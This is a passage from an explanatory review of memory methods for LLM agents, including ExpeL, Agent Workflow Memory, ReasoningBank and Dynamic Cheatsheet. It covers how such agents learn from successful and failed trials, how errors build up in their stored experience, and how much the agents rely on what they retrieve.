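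With a single attempt at each task, ExpeL did about as well as Reflexion with three retries on HotpotQA (39% against 40%) and somewhat better on ALFWorld (59% against 54%). But Reflexion received feedback on whether each attempt at a test task had succeeded, while ExpeL used such feedback only during practice. When Zhao and colleagues gave ExpeL three retries with reflections on ALFWorld, it reached 64%. They didn't report results for retries without reflections.

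### Where ExpeL's gains came from

GPT-4 wrote the rules for an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, so the agent benefited partly from a stronger model's advice. When GPT-3.5 wrote the rules instead, the agent scored 32% on HotpotQA, four points above ReAct, compared with 11 points above with GPT-4's rules. The agent also scored 32% with rules that Zhao and colleagues wrote by hand after studying its mistakes.

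The reflections had helped the agent succeed more often, but giving them to GPT-4 along with the agent's trials made the rules worse, and the score fell to 29%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some reflections contained hallucinations that misled GPT-4.

Practice trials made the rules more useful on HotpotQA. Rules based only on the worked examples in the original prompt gave no advantage over ReAct. Rules from single practice attempts did better, and rules from practice with retries did best.

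ExpeL's performance also depended on how it chose examples. On ALFWorld, it scored 59% when it retrieved trajectories from similar tasks and 42.5% when it picked successful trajectories at random, little better than ReAct's 40%. Choosing trajectories whose reasoning resembled the agent's latest thought gave 48.5%. This method can change the examples during a trial, which may have disrupted the agent's reasoning.

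Zhao and colleagues also tested whether lessons from HotpotQA would help with FEVER, a set of claims that an agent must check against Wikipedia. GPT-4 read the HotpotQA rules and a few solved FEVER examples, then condensed the rules into a paragraph of advice. The agent scored 70% with this paragraph and 63% without it. When GPT-4 adapted the rules without seeing FEVER examples, the agent scored 65%.

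The result is encouraging, but the experiment lacks a control in which GPT-4 writes advice from the FEVER examples alone. The published advice is to search precisely, rephrase failed queries and check the evidence before answering. GPT-4 could probably have suggested most of this without any experience of HotpotQA.

### What later systems changed

ExpeL needs a set of practice tasks and a reliable way to tell whether each trial succeeded. Its successors mostly drop these requirements and learn while working through a stream of tasks, using a model to judge the results. They also differ in what they store.

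*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao et al., 2024) had an agent save step-by-step procedures from successful trials. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) stored short strategies from both successes and failures. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) kept one sheet of notes that the model rewrites as it works.

| Method | What it stores | Who judges the trial | How the memory changes | What the agent reads | An original result |
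|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Rules and successful trajectories | The environment or an outcome label | GPT-4 edits the rules | All rules and the most similar successes | ALFWorld, GPT-3.5: 40% to 59% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, online | Procedures | A language model | Each success adds procedures | All procedures for the current website | WebArena, GPT-4: 23.5% to 35.5% |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies and warnings | The agent's own model | Each trial adds up to three items | Items from the most similar past task | WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro: 46.7% to 53.9% |
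| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Notes, strategies and code | The model that rewrites the sheet | The model rewrites the whole sheet | The whole sheet | AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 23.3% to 50.0% |

These results come from different models and tests, so the size of the gains doesn't rank the methods.

### Procedures from successful trials

A workflow in Agent Workflow Memory has a short description of a goal and the steps to reach it. Each step gives the state of the web page, the reasoning behind the next action and the action itself. The model replaces details with placeholders, so a trial of buying dry cat food might yield a workflow for finding any product by name. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) classifies these workflows as procedural memory, or knowledge of how to do something.

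In the online version, a language model judges each trial. If it judges the trial a success, the agent's model extracts workflows from it and adds them to the memory for that website. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name and later extended the procedure to look up the place's zip code. An offline version extracts workflows from annotated examples before testing begins.

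Agent Workflow Memory is best known for scoring 35.5% on WebArena, a 51% relative improvement over the 23.5% of an earlier agent, BrowserGym. But BrowserGym had read each page in two formats. When Wang and colleagues ran it with only the format their own agent used, it scored 15.0%, so the gain in this closer comparison was 20.5 points. Agent Workflow Memory also slightly outperformed SteP, which scored 33.0% using 14 workflows written by human experts.

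Many WebArena tasks come from the same template and differ only in details such as a product name, which makes a saved procedure unusually useful. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues tested the method on a subset with only one task per template. It scored 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for BrowserGym. The 12.7-point gain was smaller than on the full benchmark, but the workflows still helped on tasks that were not near-copies of earlier ones.

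Having a model rewrite trials into workflows may not have been necessary on WebArena. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple program that removed invalid actions and duplicate trajectories, then stored the rest whole. It scored 35.6%, about the same as the model-written workflows did.

The rewritten workflows did better on Mind2Web, a benchmark that compares each action with a recorded solution. GPT-4 chose the right action in 45.1% of steps with workflows from the model, 43.4% with those from the program and 36.2% with MindAct, an earlier method. But a Mind2Web task fails if any step is wrong, and GPT-4 completed only 4.8% of tasks even with the best workflows.

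A workflow can also become a new action that the agent calls by name. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, similarly stores its skills as executable programs. When Wang and colleagues offered workflows in this form, GPT-4 used them in only 18.5% of tasks. Fixed sequences of actions could also fail when a page changed partway through. For example, a program for booking flights could type "New York" but not choose from the list of airports that then appeared.

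*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Agent Workflow Memory has no way to learn from failures, recoveries or inefficient runs. The agent can also save a faulty procedure if the judge mistakes a failed trial for a success.

### Strategies from successes and failures

ReasoningBank collects lessons from both successful and failed trials. After a task, the agent's own model reads the trajectory and judges whether it succeeded. Following a second prompt, the model then works out why the trial succeeded or, if it failed, what caused the failure and how to prevent it. It writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The prompt prohibits references to specific websites or queries. The program adds the new items to the memory without merging or deleting any.

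For a new task, the program finds the most similar past task and adds the items stored from it to the prompt. The agent has to discuss at each step whether to use them. In one example, a user asked for the date of their first purchase from a shop. Without a memory, the agent looked at a table of recent orders and gave the most recent date. With ReasoningBank, it opened the full order history and found the correct date.

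Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site because of technical problems. They compared it with workflows and with Synapse, a method that reuses whole successful trajectories. All three used the same procedures for retrieving and adding memories.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
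| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain of 7.2 points is about 49 tasks. ReasoningBank also raised that model's success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 54.0% to 57.4%. Workflows added at most 3.6 points on WebArena and slightly lowered Claude's score, a much weaker result than with GPT-4. Newer models may already be able to carry out many of the procedures without them. The retrieval method also differed from the original, in which the agent read all the workflows for a website.

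Most of the benefit seems to have come from successes. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without a memory, 46.5% with items from successes alone and 49.7% with items from failures as well. The failures added 3.2 points, or six tasks. Adding failed trials to the workflow method lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because a failed trial is a poor procedure to copy. These scores don't measure whether lessons from failures alone help with new tasks.

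Because ReasoningBank has no outcome labels, it relies on the model to judge whether its own trials succeeded. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 72.7% of trials correctly. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly flipping a share of the true labels. Success rates were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest with the true labels.

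This suggests the method can tolerate a fair number of mistakes, but random errors may do less harm than real ones. A model is likely to mark a failed trial as successful when the mistake is plausible, and it may then repeatedly store the same bad advice. Random flips spread the errors over unrelated trials.

The score on the shopping tasks fell when the agent retrieved more advice, from 49.7% with items from one past task to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that additional items introduce conflicts or noise.

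Reading so little of the memory also limits token use. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes ReasoningBank's store as growing quickly and adding substantial token overhead, in contrast to the compact store of Agent Workflow Memory. Although ReasoningBank's store grows with every task, the prompt need not grow with it. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, ReasoningBank used only 4.3% more tokens per task than the agent without a memory, including the tokens for judging trials and writing items. Agent Workflow Memory used 16.8% more than the same baseline.

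The same experiments allow a rough comparison between ReasoningBank and simply retrying. Without a memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 52.4% of the shopping tasks at least once in five trials. With ReasoningBank, it solved 49.7% in a single trial, using about a fifth of the compute. To benefit fully from the five trials, a user would also need to know which one had succeeded. When the model chose the best trial itself, the success rate was only 42.2%. However, ReasoningBank's advantage relies on experience from other shopping tasks, which a user with a single task wouldn't have.

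Ouyang and colleagues also combined the two approaches. The agent attempted each task five times, and the model compared all five trials before writing its items. ExpeL similarly compares failed and successful trials, but here the model had no labels showing which trials had succeeded. On the shopping tasks, the trial the model chose as best succeeded 55.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% when it wrote items from each trial separately. The difference is five tasks, so comparing the trials may have added little.

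### One sheet of notes, rewritten

Dynamic Cheatsheet doesn't keep a separate record of lessons from each task. It has one document, which the model reads before answering a question and rewrites afterwards. If Mᵢ is the sheet before question xᵢ and ỹᵢ is the model's answer, the two steps are:

ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ)

Gen and Cur are usually the same model with different prompts. Without access to the reference answer, Cur assesses whether Gen's answer seems correct, what to keep from it and which older notes to change or remove. In a second version, the program retrieves the three most similar past questions and their answers, and the model uses them to update the sheet before it attempts the new question.

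On 100 puzzles from Game of 24, an arithmetic game, GPT-4o solved 10% with a basic prompt and 99% with the retrieval version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. Early in the sequence, it wrote a short Python program that tried every combination of numbers and operations. It saved the program on the sheet and reused it for the remaining puzzles. An agent with the same instructions, including those on writing and running code, but a permanently empty sheet scored 19%, so most of the gain came from the memory.

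Game of 24 is close to an ideal case, though, because one program solves every puzzle and the model can easily check whether an answer equals 24. The gain still depended on the model finding that program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%.

The empty sheet is also an important control for the other results. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 7 correctly with the basic prompt, 11 with the fuller instructions and an empty sheet, and 15 with a working sheet. About half of the gain therefore came from the instructions.

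On a larger set of 133 AIME questions, Claude answered about 40 correctly with an empty sheet and 54 with the retrieval version. But it answered 52 when the program pasted similar past questions and answers into the prompt, without a sheet. Most of the benefit of memory on these questions came from seeing earlier solutions, and rewriting them as general notes added little.

The extra attempts the method allows don't seem to explain its gain on AIME. Taking the most common of three answers left Claude's accuracy with the basic prompt unchanged at 23.3%. But the method used more tokens, averaging about 1,800 per question on AIME 2024, compared with 370 for the basic prompt.

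Weaker models benefited less. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o-mini did worse with either version of the sheet than with the basic prompt. Suzgun and colleagues explain that smaller models produce too few correct solutions to fill the sheet with good material and have trouble using the material it does contain. Model size doesn't fully explain the losses, since GPT-4o's accuracy on engineering questions also fell, from 53.2% to 44.0%, with the basic version of the sheet.

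### Adding entries instead of rewriting

Rewriting keeps the notes short, but it can also lose lessons, because the model has to copy each old lesson into every new version of the sheet. Suzgun and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote a remark that the previous content was preserved instead of reproducing it. The program then saved the remark in place of the content. They suggested a structured database as one solution, so that the model wouldn't have to regenerate large amounts of text.

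ACE avoids the problem by storing its lessons as separate entries in a playbook and adding new ones individually. The model doesn't have to copy old entries to keep them, so a bad update can't erase the whole memory. But mistaken entries also stay until something removes them, and an agent that reads the full playbook has more text to process as the playbook grows. ExpeL used counts in an early attempt to prune such a list, while ReasoningBank leaves every item in its store and relies on retrieval to keep most of them out of the prompt.

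## Whether lessons from failures are correct and carry over to new tasks

All of these memory systems rely on a model to work out why a trial succeeded or failed. After a success, the model can copy what the agent did, but after a failure it has to find the mistake, and many different mistakes could explain the same result.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A shopping agent that buys the wrong camera after 15 actions may have misread the request, searched too narrowly, skipped a good result or forgotten to select an option. Each mistake would receive the same verdict but call for a different lesson. To identify the mistake, the model has to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at one step, which the trajectory doesn't record.

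To test whether a model can find the cause of a failure, researchers have people mark the earliest step that caused it, then ask the model to name that step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Who&When, a collection of logs from failed agent runs.

| Model | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Long logs (about 29 steps) |
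|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The percentages imply that the test set has only 28 long logs, so the best and worst models are four logs apart. But even these recent models missed the marked step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

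The original mistake in a failed run can be hard to find because later steps often look worse. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and then makes more mistakes trying to recover. A model that looks for the most obvious error will pick one of those later mistakes. Their method passes blame back from suspicious steps to the earlier steps they depend on. Using a model with 9 billion weights, it found the step marked as the original mistake in 23% to 62% of failures, depending on the data set, which was better than any of the six prompting methods they tried with the same model.

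Models may also hold more information about the mistake than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model itself found it in at most 14.3% when prompted. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it may partly have learned where in a log mistakes usually occur.

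### Reflections about the wrong object

A wrong diagnosis can do lasting damage once the agent stores it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call to a program always fails, avoids the call from then on, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for such errors in published logs of Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5. They picked out 16 ALFWorld tasks where at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

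Dixit and colleagues then replaced the open-ended diagnosis with a list of failures that a program extracted from the trajectory. The list contained actions that had drawn the reply "Nothing happens" and actions the agent had repeated. The new prompt also restated the task. The share of reflections naming the right object rose to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks within ten trials, compared with two when it had no memory.

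The result was similar on four HumanEval problems with repetitive reflections. On one, the agent had written nine times that its program failed to update the bounds of a search, without identifying an input that caused the failure. The researchers had a program supply the failed test and error type, but the number of solved problems stayed at two. The agent failed one problem it had previously solved and newly solved another on its first attempt, before writing any reflection.

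The ALFWorld evidence is inconsistent, however. Dixit and colleagues report that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten trials, but they also list how many trials it needed to solve each one, and 12 of those numbers are below ten. By those numbers, the agent did much better with its supposedly false reflections than without a memory. The researchers took the correct object from the name of each task's folder. If the folders didn't match the logs, the reflections may have described the right tasks, which would explain both the reported zero and the agent's later successes.

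### Learning from failures alone

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* reports a much broader test. Each agent started with an empty memory and worked through a stream of tasks that its model had already failed three times. A control program checked every new trial and passed on only the failed trajectories for lesson-writing, so nothing from a successful trial entered the agent's memory.

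The model received whatever the environment had returned during each trial, including error messages, but no outcome labels, scores or correct answers. It wasn't told that all the trajectories it received were failures.

The researchers tested three methods that store different kinds of text. ReasoningBank stores short strategies. SkillOpt keeps a single document of instructions, and a program accepts an edit only if it improves the score on a separate validation set. Evo-Harness stores general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task, and gives the agent the relevant ones before each attempt. The ten models ranged from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the environments were ALFWorld, WebShop and corrected versions of WebArena and τ²-Bench.

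After each memory update, each agent retried the failed tasks once with the new lessons in its prompt. The researchers also froze the memory at intervals and tested it on held-out tasks. The agents solved some of the tasks they had originally failed, but their held-out scores rarely rose and sometimes fell.

| Environment | Method and model | Held-out score before | Held-out score after |
|---|---|---|---|
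| WebArena, Reddit site | ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| WebArena, Reddit site | ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| WebArena, shop administration | ReasoningBank, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| WebShop (mean reward × 100) | SkillOpt, GLM-5.1 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| WebShop (mean reward × 100) | SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 32.2 |
| WebShop (mean reward × 100) | Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 23.8 |

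The Reddit site has only 27 held-out tasks, so the second row represents a loss of two tasks. The evidence is that combinations rarely improved. Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt was one of the few that clearly did.

On the WebArena sites, the agents recovered between 3.5% and 15.4% of the source tasks. Some of these recoveries may be luck, since a plain retry can solve a task the agent has failed four times.

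More experience didn't solve the problem. The researchers extended the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks for three models, again using only tasks that each model had failed three times. Qwen3.5-27B's held-out performance with Evo-Harness declined further, and Qwen3.5-4B's performance with SkillOpt levelled off, while the agent continued to recover some of the source tasks in both cases.

### Four kinds of faulty lesson

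Three annotators compared the failed trajectories with the lessons that Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol had drawn from them. They looked for four kinds of error.

**False success** means treating part of a failure as good practice. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and looked for the lamp until it ran out of steps. The stored lesson included praise for the search and a recommendation to check every container of one type before moving on to the next.

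**Misattribution** means missing the real cause of a failure or inventing one. An agent had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page under office products. It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" under home goods instead and decided it was close enough. The lesson was to confirm the current page from its navigation links and filters. But the agent had already checked these, and they had correctly shown that the page had a different name.

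**Distortion** occurs when the model's explanation is sound but the stored rule changes its meaning. WebShop requires an agent on a results page to click "Back to Search" before starting a new search. The model's explanation of this was correct, but the stored rule was to click the button whenever the agent was on a results page, so an agent that followed it could never open a product.

**Harmful guidance** is an unsupported judgment that becomes an instruction likely to cause more failures. After one failed phone-support task, the model stored a rule to transfer customers to a human if they still couldn't find a setting after three explanations. In two later trials, the agent cited the rule and transferred the customer while repairs were still available. In one of them, the agent had caused the confusion by asking the customer to find menu items that didn't exist. Both trials failed, though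 the researchers didn't rerun them without the rule.

The next table gives the share of reviewed updates with each error, as a range across environments. One update can contain several errors. GPT-5.6 Sol used only Evo-Harness, so the last two columns give the fairest comparison between the models.

| Error | Qwen3.5-27B, all three methods | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
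| False success | 28–44% | 28–30% | 20–32% |
| Misattribution | 31–53% | 32–44% | 25–39% |
| Distortion | 24–35% | 24–35% | 20–26% |
| Harmful guidance | 33–43% | 33–37% | 23–27% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but about a quarter of its updates still contained harmful guidance. Some of the false successes probably resulted from the experiment's design, because a model that doesn't know a trial failed can easily mistake it for a success. An outcome label would prevent that mistake.

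### Correct lessons that don't transfer

Faulty lessons do not seem to be the whole problem. The researchers tested five combinations of model, method and environment, keeping only the lessons that people had verified as correct. The agents recovered slightly more source tasks in all five, but in four their final held-out scores were no higher than without any memory.

The verified lessons were mostly about specific steps and conditions in the source task. A correct lesson may also add little to what the agent already knows. In the Python bug repairs, for example, the lessons mostly named files that the failed attempt had already edited.

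Another possible reason is that the lessons came from tasks the model had failed repeatedly, while the held-out tasks weren't selected for difficulty. Advice about unusually hard tasks may be irrelevant to ordinary ones, or even distracting.

*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested whether agents could use good advice when given it. Ray and Goyal wrote rules of 15 to 38 words for eight kinds of short text game, such as collecting coins or following "Simon says" commands. With these rules, the combined success rate of two older models with about 7 billion parameters rose from 15.6% to 20.6% (95% interval for the gain: 1.9 to 9.4 percentage points). The models could follow a useful rule, at least when people also specified which game it was for.

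The models were much worse at writing such rules from their own trajectories. In a separate test, they won 16.9% of games with the original instructions, 11.3% with rules based on short summaries of past games, and 15.0% with rules based on fuller step-by-step records. Since the agents lost most games, these rules were presumably based mostly on losses.

Ray and Goyal also compared different actions from the same point in a game, making it much clearer which action mattered. But the success rate with the resulting rules was 1.25 points lower than with the original instructions. Such a comparison shows only that one action was better in one situation. To turn it into a rule, the model has to decide which other situations are similar enough, and it often copied an incidental detail or made the advice too broad. The experiment produced only seven valid rules, too few to judge how well the approach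 could work with more data.

Ray and Goyal judged seven of the 32 rules from summaries and step-by-step records to be sound strategies. Of the rest, nine were based on a misunderstanding of the game, nine were too vague, five relied on details of a particular game and two were malformed. One person sorted the rules, knowing how the model had produced each one.

Testing the rules before use didn't reliably separate good ones from bad ones. In the same-point experiment, one model's rule for the coin game passed validation on eight games, then cut the model's wins on new games from five out of 20 to one. An arithmetic rule that failed validation later raised wins from one to two.

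### What a successful trial adds

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* relaxed the conditions for Qwen3.5-27B to find out what was missing. Learning from successful trials gave substantially larger held-out gains than learning from failures. It also produced the highest final scores on all four WebArena sites, and on WebShop with SkillOpt. Learning from a mixture of successes and failures helped too, but generally less.

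Outcome feedback had only a limited effect, even though in τ²-Bench it listed the actions the agent should have taken, sometimes down to the exact address to enter. The researchers also let the model resume a failed task for 5, 10 or 20 extra turns while it was reflecting. This brought modest improvements, and 20 turns were only slightly better than 5.

A success can be much more informative than a correct diagnosis of a failure. A task with ten steps and five possible actions at each step has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences. If only one sequence works, a successful trial identifies it. If the agent fails and the model correctly determines that the first two actions were right and the third was wrong, there are still four options for the third step and five for each of the remaining seven, or 312,500 sequences. Even if the model also learns the correct third action, 78,125 remain.

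Real tasks usually have more than one solution, and a language model starts with good guesses about most steps. But an agent that goes wrong early may never reach the later steps under the right conditions, so its trajectory may contain no evidence about what works there. A successful trajectory also shows that its steps work together.

The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of successes, because the successful and failed trials came from different tasks. The model had already solved each task in the successful trials three times, whereas it had failed every task in the failure-only stream. Lessons from the easier tasks may have been better suited to the held-out tasks the model was able to solve. Still, in ReasoningBank's original tests on shopping tasks, successes also accounted for most of the gain.

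Successful trajectories can also mislead an agent, since past success doesn't guarantee that a memory will suit the current task (*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, 2026). In a case from *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a coding agent copied commands from an earlier project into another, where they caused errors. A more general lesson, to inspect the project before changing the code, led to a successful solution.

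### Where failures taught more than successes

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. GPT-5-mini attempted 244 tasks and wrote a rule after each one. The researchers then tested the model on 76 new tasks with the same apps but different contacts, files and calendars, and averaged the results over three runs.

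| Rules in the prompt | Execution tasks (48) | Search tasks (28) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 53.6% | 48.3% |
| From successes only | 52.1% | 47.6% | 49.9% |
| From failures only | 50.0% | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| From both | 51.4% | 60.7% | 56.1% |

The average gives the 28 search tasks as much weight as the 48 execution tasks. If every task counts equally, the failure-only rules lead the success-only rules by about six points instead of nine. The lead comes entirely from the search tasks, where it is about six tasks per run. Allard and colleagues suggest that rules from failures help the agent avoid unproductive searches, while rules from successes reinforce sequences of actions that work.

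The conditions were also much more favourable to learning from failure. GPT-5-mini could already solve about half of the tasks, so many of its failures probably involved one or two mistakes in an otherwise workable plan. This is like the ten-step example with most of the steps already settled, where ruling out one bad action helps much more. The apps behaved the same way in the new tasks, so a rule about a tool remained valid.

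For example, the agent tried to send an email using people's names instead of their addresses, and the tool rejected it. The agent corrected the error and sent the message, but the model still gave the error as the only cause of the failure. That diagnosis may well have been wrong, but the resulting rule, to look up addresses first, was good advice for any task that involves email.

Allard and colleagues also told the model whether each trial had succeeded. When the model had to judge this itself, it was right 70% of the time, and the average score with rules from both successful and failed trials fell from 56.1% to 51.2%, still above the 48.3% without rules. Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.2, a stronger model that chose which 20 rules to show the agent for each task.

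Better results on the source tasks didn't always carry over to new ones. In one variant, the agent used its growing set of rules while it was still collecting experience. Its success rate on the source search tasks rose from 53.8% to 59.9%, but its average on the test tasks fell from 56.1% to 50.7%. Allard and colleagues suggest that the guided agent made fewer of the basic mistakes that are likely on a new task, so its rules no longer covered them.

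A failed trial can also contain useful successes. *EmbodiExp* (2026) describes a method that divides each trajectory of an agent carrying out physical tasks into subgoals. From a failed trial, it keeps the subgoals that the agent verifiably achieved, along with specific actions to avoid. Adding failed trials to the memory raised the success rate from 62.7% to 68.0% on 300 tasks, and from 54% to 70% on the 50 longest. Since the memory kept both the achieved subgoals and the actions to avoid, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the mistakes.

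## How agents use stored experience, and how errors build up in it

A stored lesson or trajectory affects a new task only if the program retrieves it and the model acts on it. Two studies seem to disagree about how much agents rely on what is retrieved. In one, agents followed past cases so closely that they repeated the mistakes in them. In the other, agents often did about as well when the researchers replaced their lessons with meaningless symbols.

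### Following a similar case

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran three agents on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one predicted the path a car should take over the next few seconds (2,000), and one identified the type of attack in a sample of network traffic (1,200). Each record in memory contained a past task and the agent's full output, but no written lesson. For each new task, the program retrieved the most similar records: four for the hospital questions, one for driving and three for network traffic.

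The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so similar outputs alone don't prove copying. But the driving agent was evidently using the paths in the records it retrieved, including the bad ones. It immediately did better when the researchers replaced the path in each retrieved record with the correct one. When they instead added random errors to its starting records, its success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

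If an agent stores its own output, a mistake it copied from an earlier record becomes an example for later tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. As a simple model, suppose an agent reads one record per task, succeeds 70% of the time when the record is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong, and stores every result. If it starts with only correct records, it succeeds on 70% of tasks at first. But 30% of its new records are then wrong, which lowers its success rate and makes more of the next records wrong. The rate eventually settles at 40%. If a checker let the agent store only correct results, the rate would stay at 70%. With a checker that accepted 90% of correct results and 30% of wrong ones, it would settle at about 61%.

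### Choosing what to store

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records to an agent's memory. Under the first, the program added nothing. Under the others, it stored every result, only those that a language model approved, or only those that matched the reference answer closely enough. The last rule stands in for a careful human checker. The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

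| Rule for adding | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Matches the reference | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Storing everything gave the hospital and driving agents more than ten times as many examples but made both perform worse. The network agent's performance hardly changed: it completed three fewer tasks out of 1,200.

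The model's approval helped a great deal on hospital records but lowered the driving score. The driving judge had to accept any path that generally headed towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions, but the benchmark measured distance from the correct path. Many of the paths the judge approved were probably safe but inaccurate, and the agent then copied the inaccuracy.

### Deleting records that don't help

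A record can pass every check when the program stores it and still be a poor example. Xiong and colleagues used the results of later tasks to find such records. Whenever the program retrieved a record, it added the outcome of the new task to the record's history. After at least five retrievals, the program deleted the record if the average outcome was too low. Under a simpler rule, it deleted records that it had rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks.

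The next table shows the effect of these rules when the program used reference answers for both adding and deleting.

| Rule for deleting | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Rarely retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor later outcomes | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both rules | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

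More than half of the records were unnecessary, since deleting the rarely retrieved ones lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. Deleting records with poor later outcomes raised all three scores, by about 90 tasks for the hospital agent and 52 for the network agent.

Apart from the starting records, every record in these memories had matched a reference answer, so the gains came largely from deleting records that looked correct. The deleted hospital records were as similar to the new tasks as the kept ones were, but the agent's new outputs resembled them less. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. For example, a stored hospital program might count all of a patient's admissions when the question was about emergency admissions. It would return the right number for a patient who had only emergency admissions, but mislead the agent on a later patient who also had other kinds.

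In the 2026 version of the paper, Xiong and colleagues describe later task results as free quality labels for the memory. These labels require no extra work if the program already checks each task, but they are only as reliable as the check. When a language model judged the network agent's results, deleting records with poor histories lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

A record can get unfair blame even when the verdict on a task is accurate. The hospital agent read four records at a time, and all four got the same credit or blame. The threshold for deletion was an average success rate of 70%, but the agent succeeded on only about 40% of tasks. A record that made no difference would therefore usually fall below the threshold, as would a good record that the program happened to retrieve for hard tasks.

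### Altering what the agent reads

Xiong and colleagues' agents read whole past cases. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* also covers written lessons, in ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, in which several agents share a memory. Across 13 models and nine environments, the researchers altered the stored text just before the agent read it, reasoning that an agent that relies on its experience should behave differently when that experience changes.

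| Alteration | Trajectories | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Heading kept, content removed | Heading kept, content removed |
| Irrelevant | Trajectories from unrelated tasks | General remarks, such as that literature has various genres |
| Shuffle | Steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Words replaced with error codes |
| Filler | Not used | Strings of symbols |

Altering trajectories usually did much more damage than altering lessons. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, G-Memory solved 78.4% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks when its memory was intact. Replacing one set of trajectories with irrelevant ones lowered this to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%, or one task fewer than with intact memory. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own trajectories lowered the score from 75.4% to 47.0%, while changes to the lessons had small and inconsistent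 effects.

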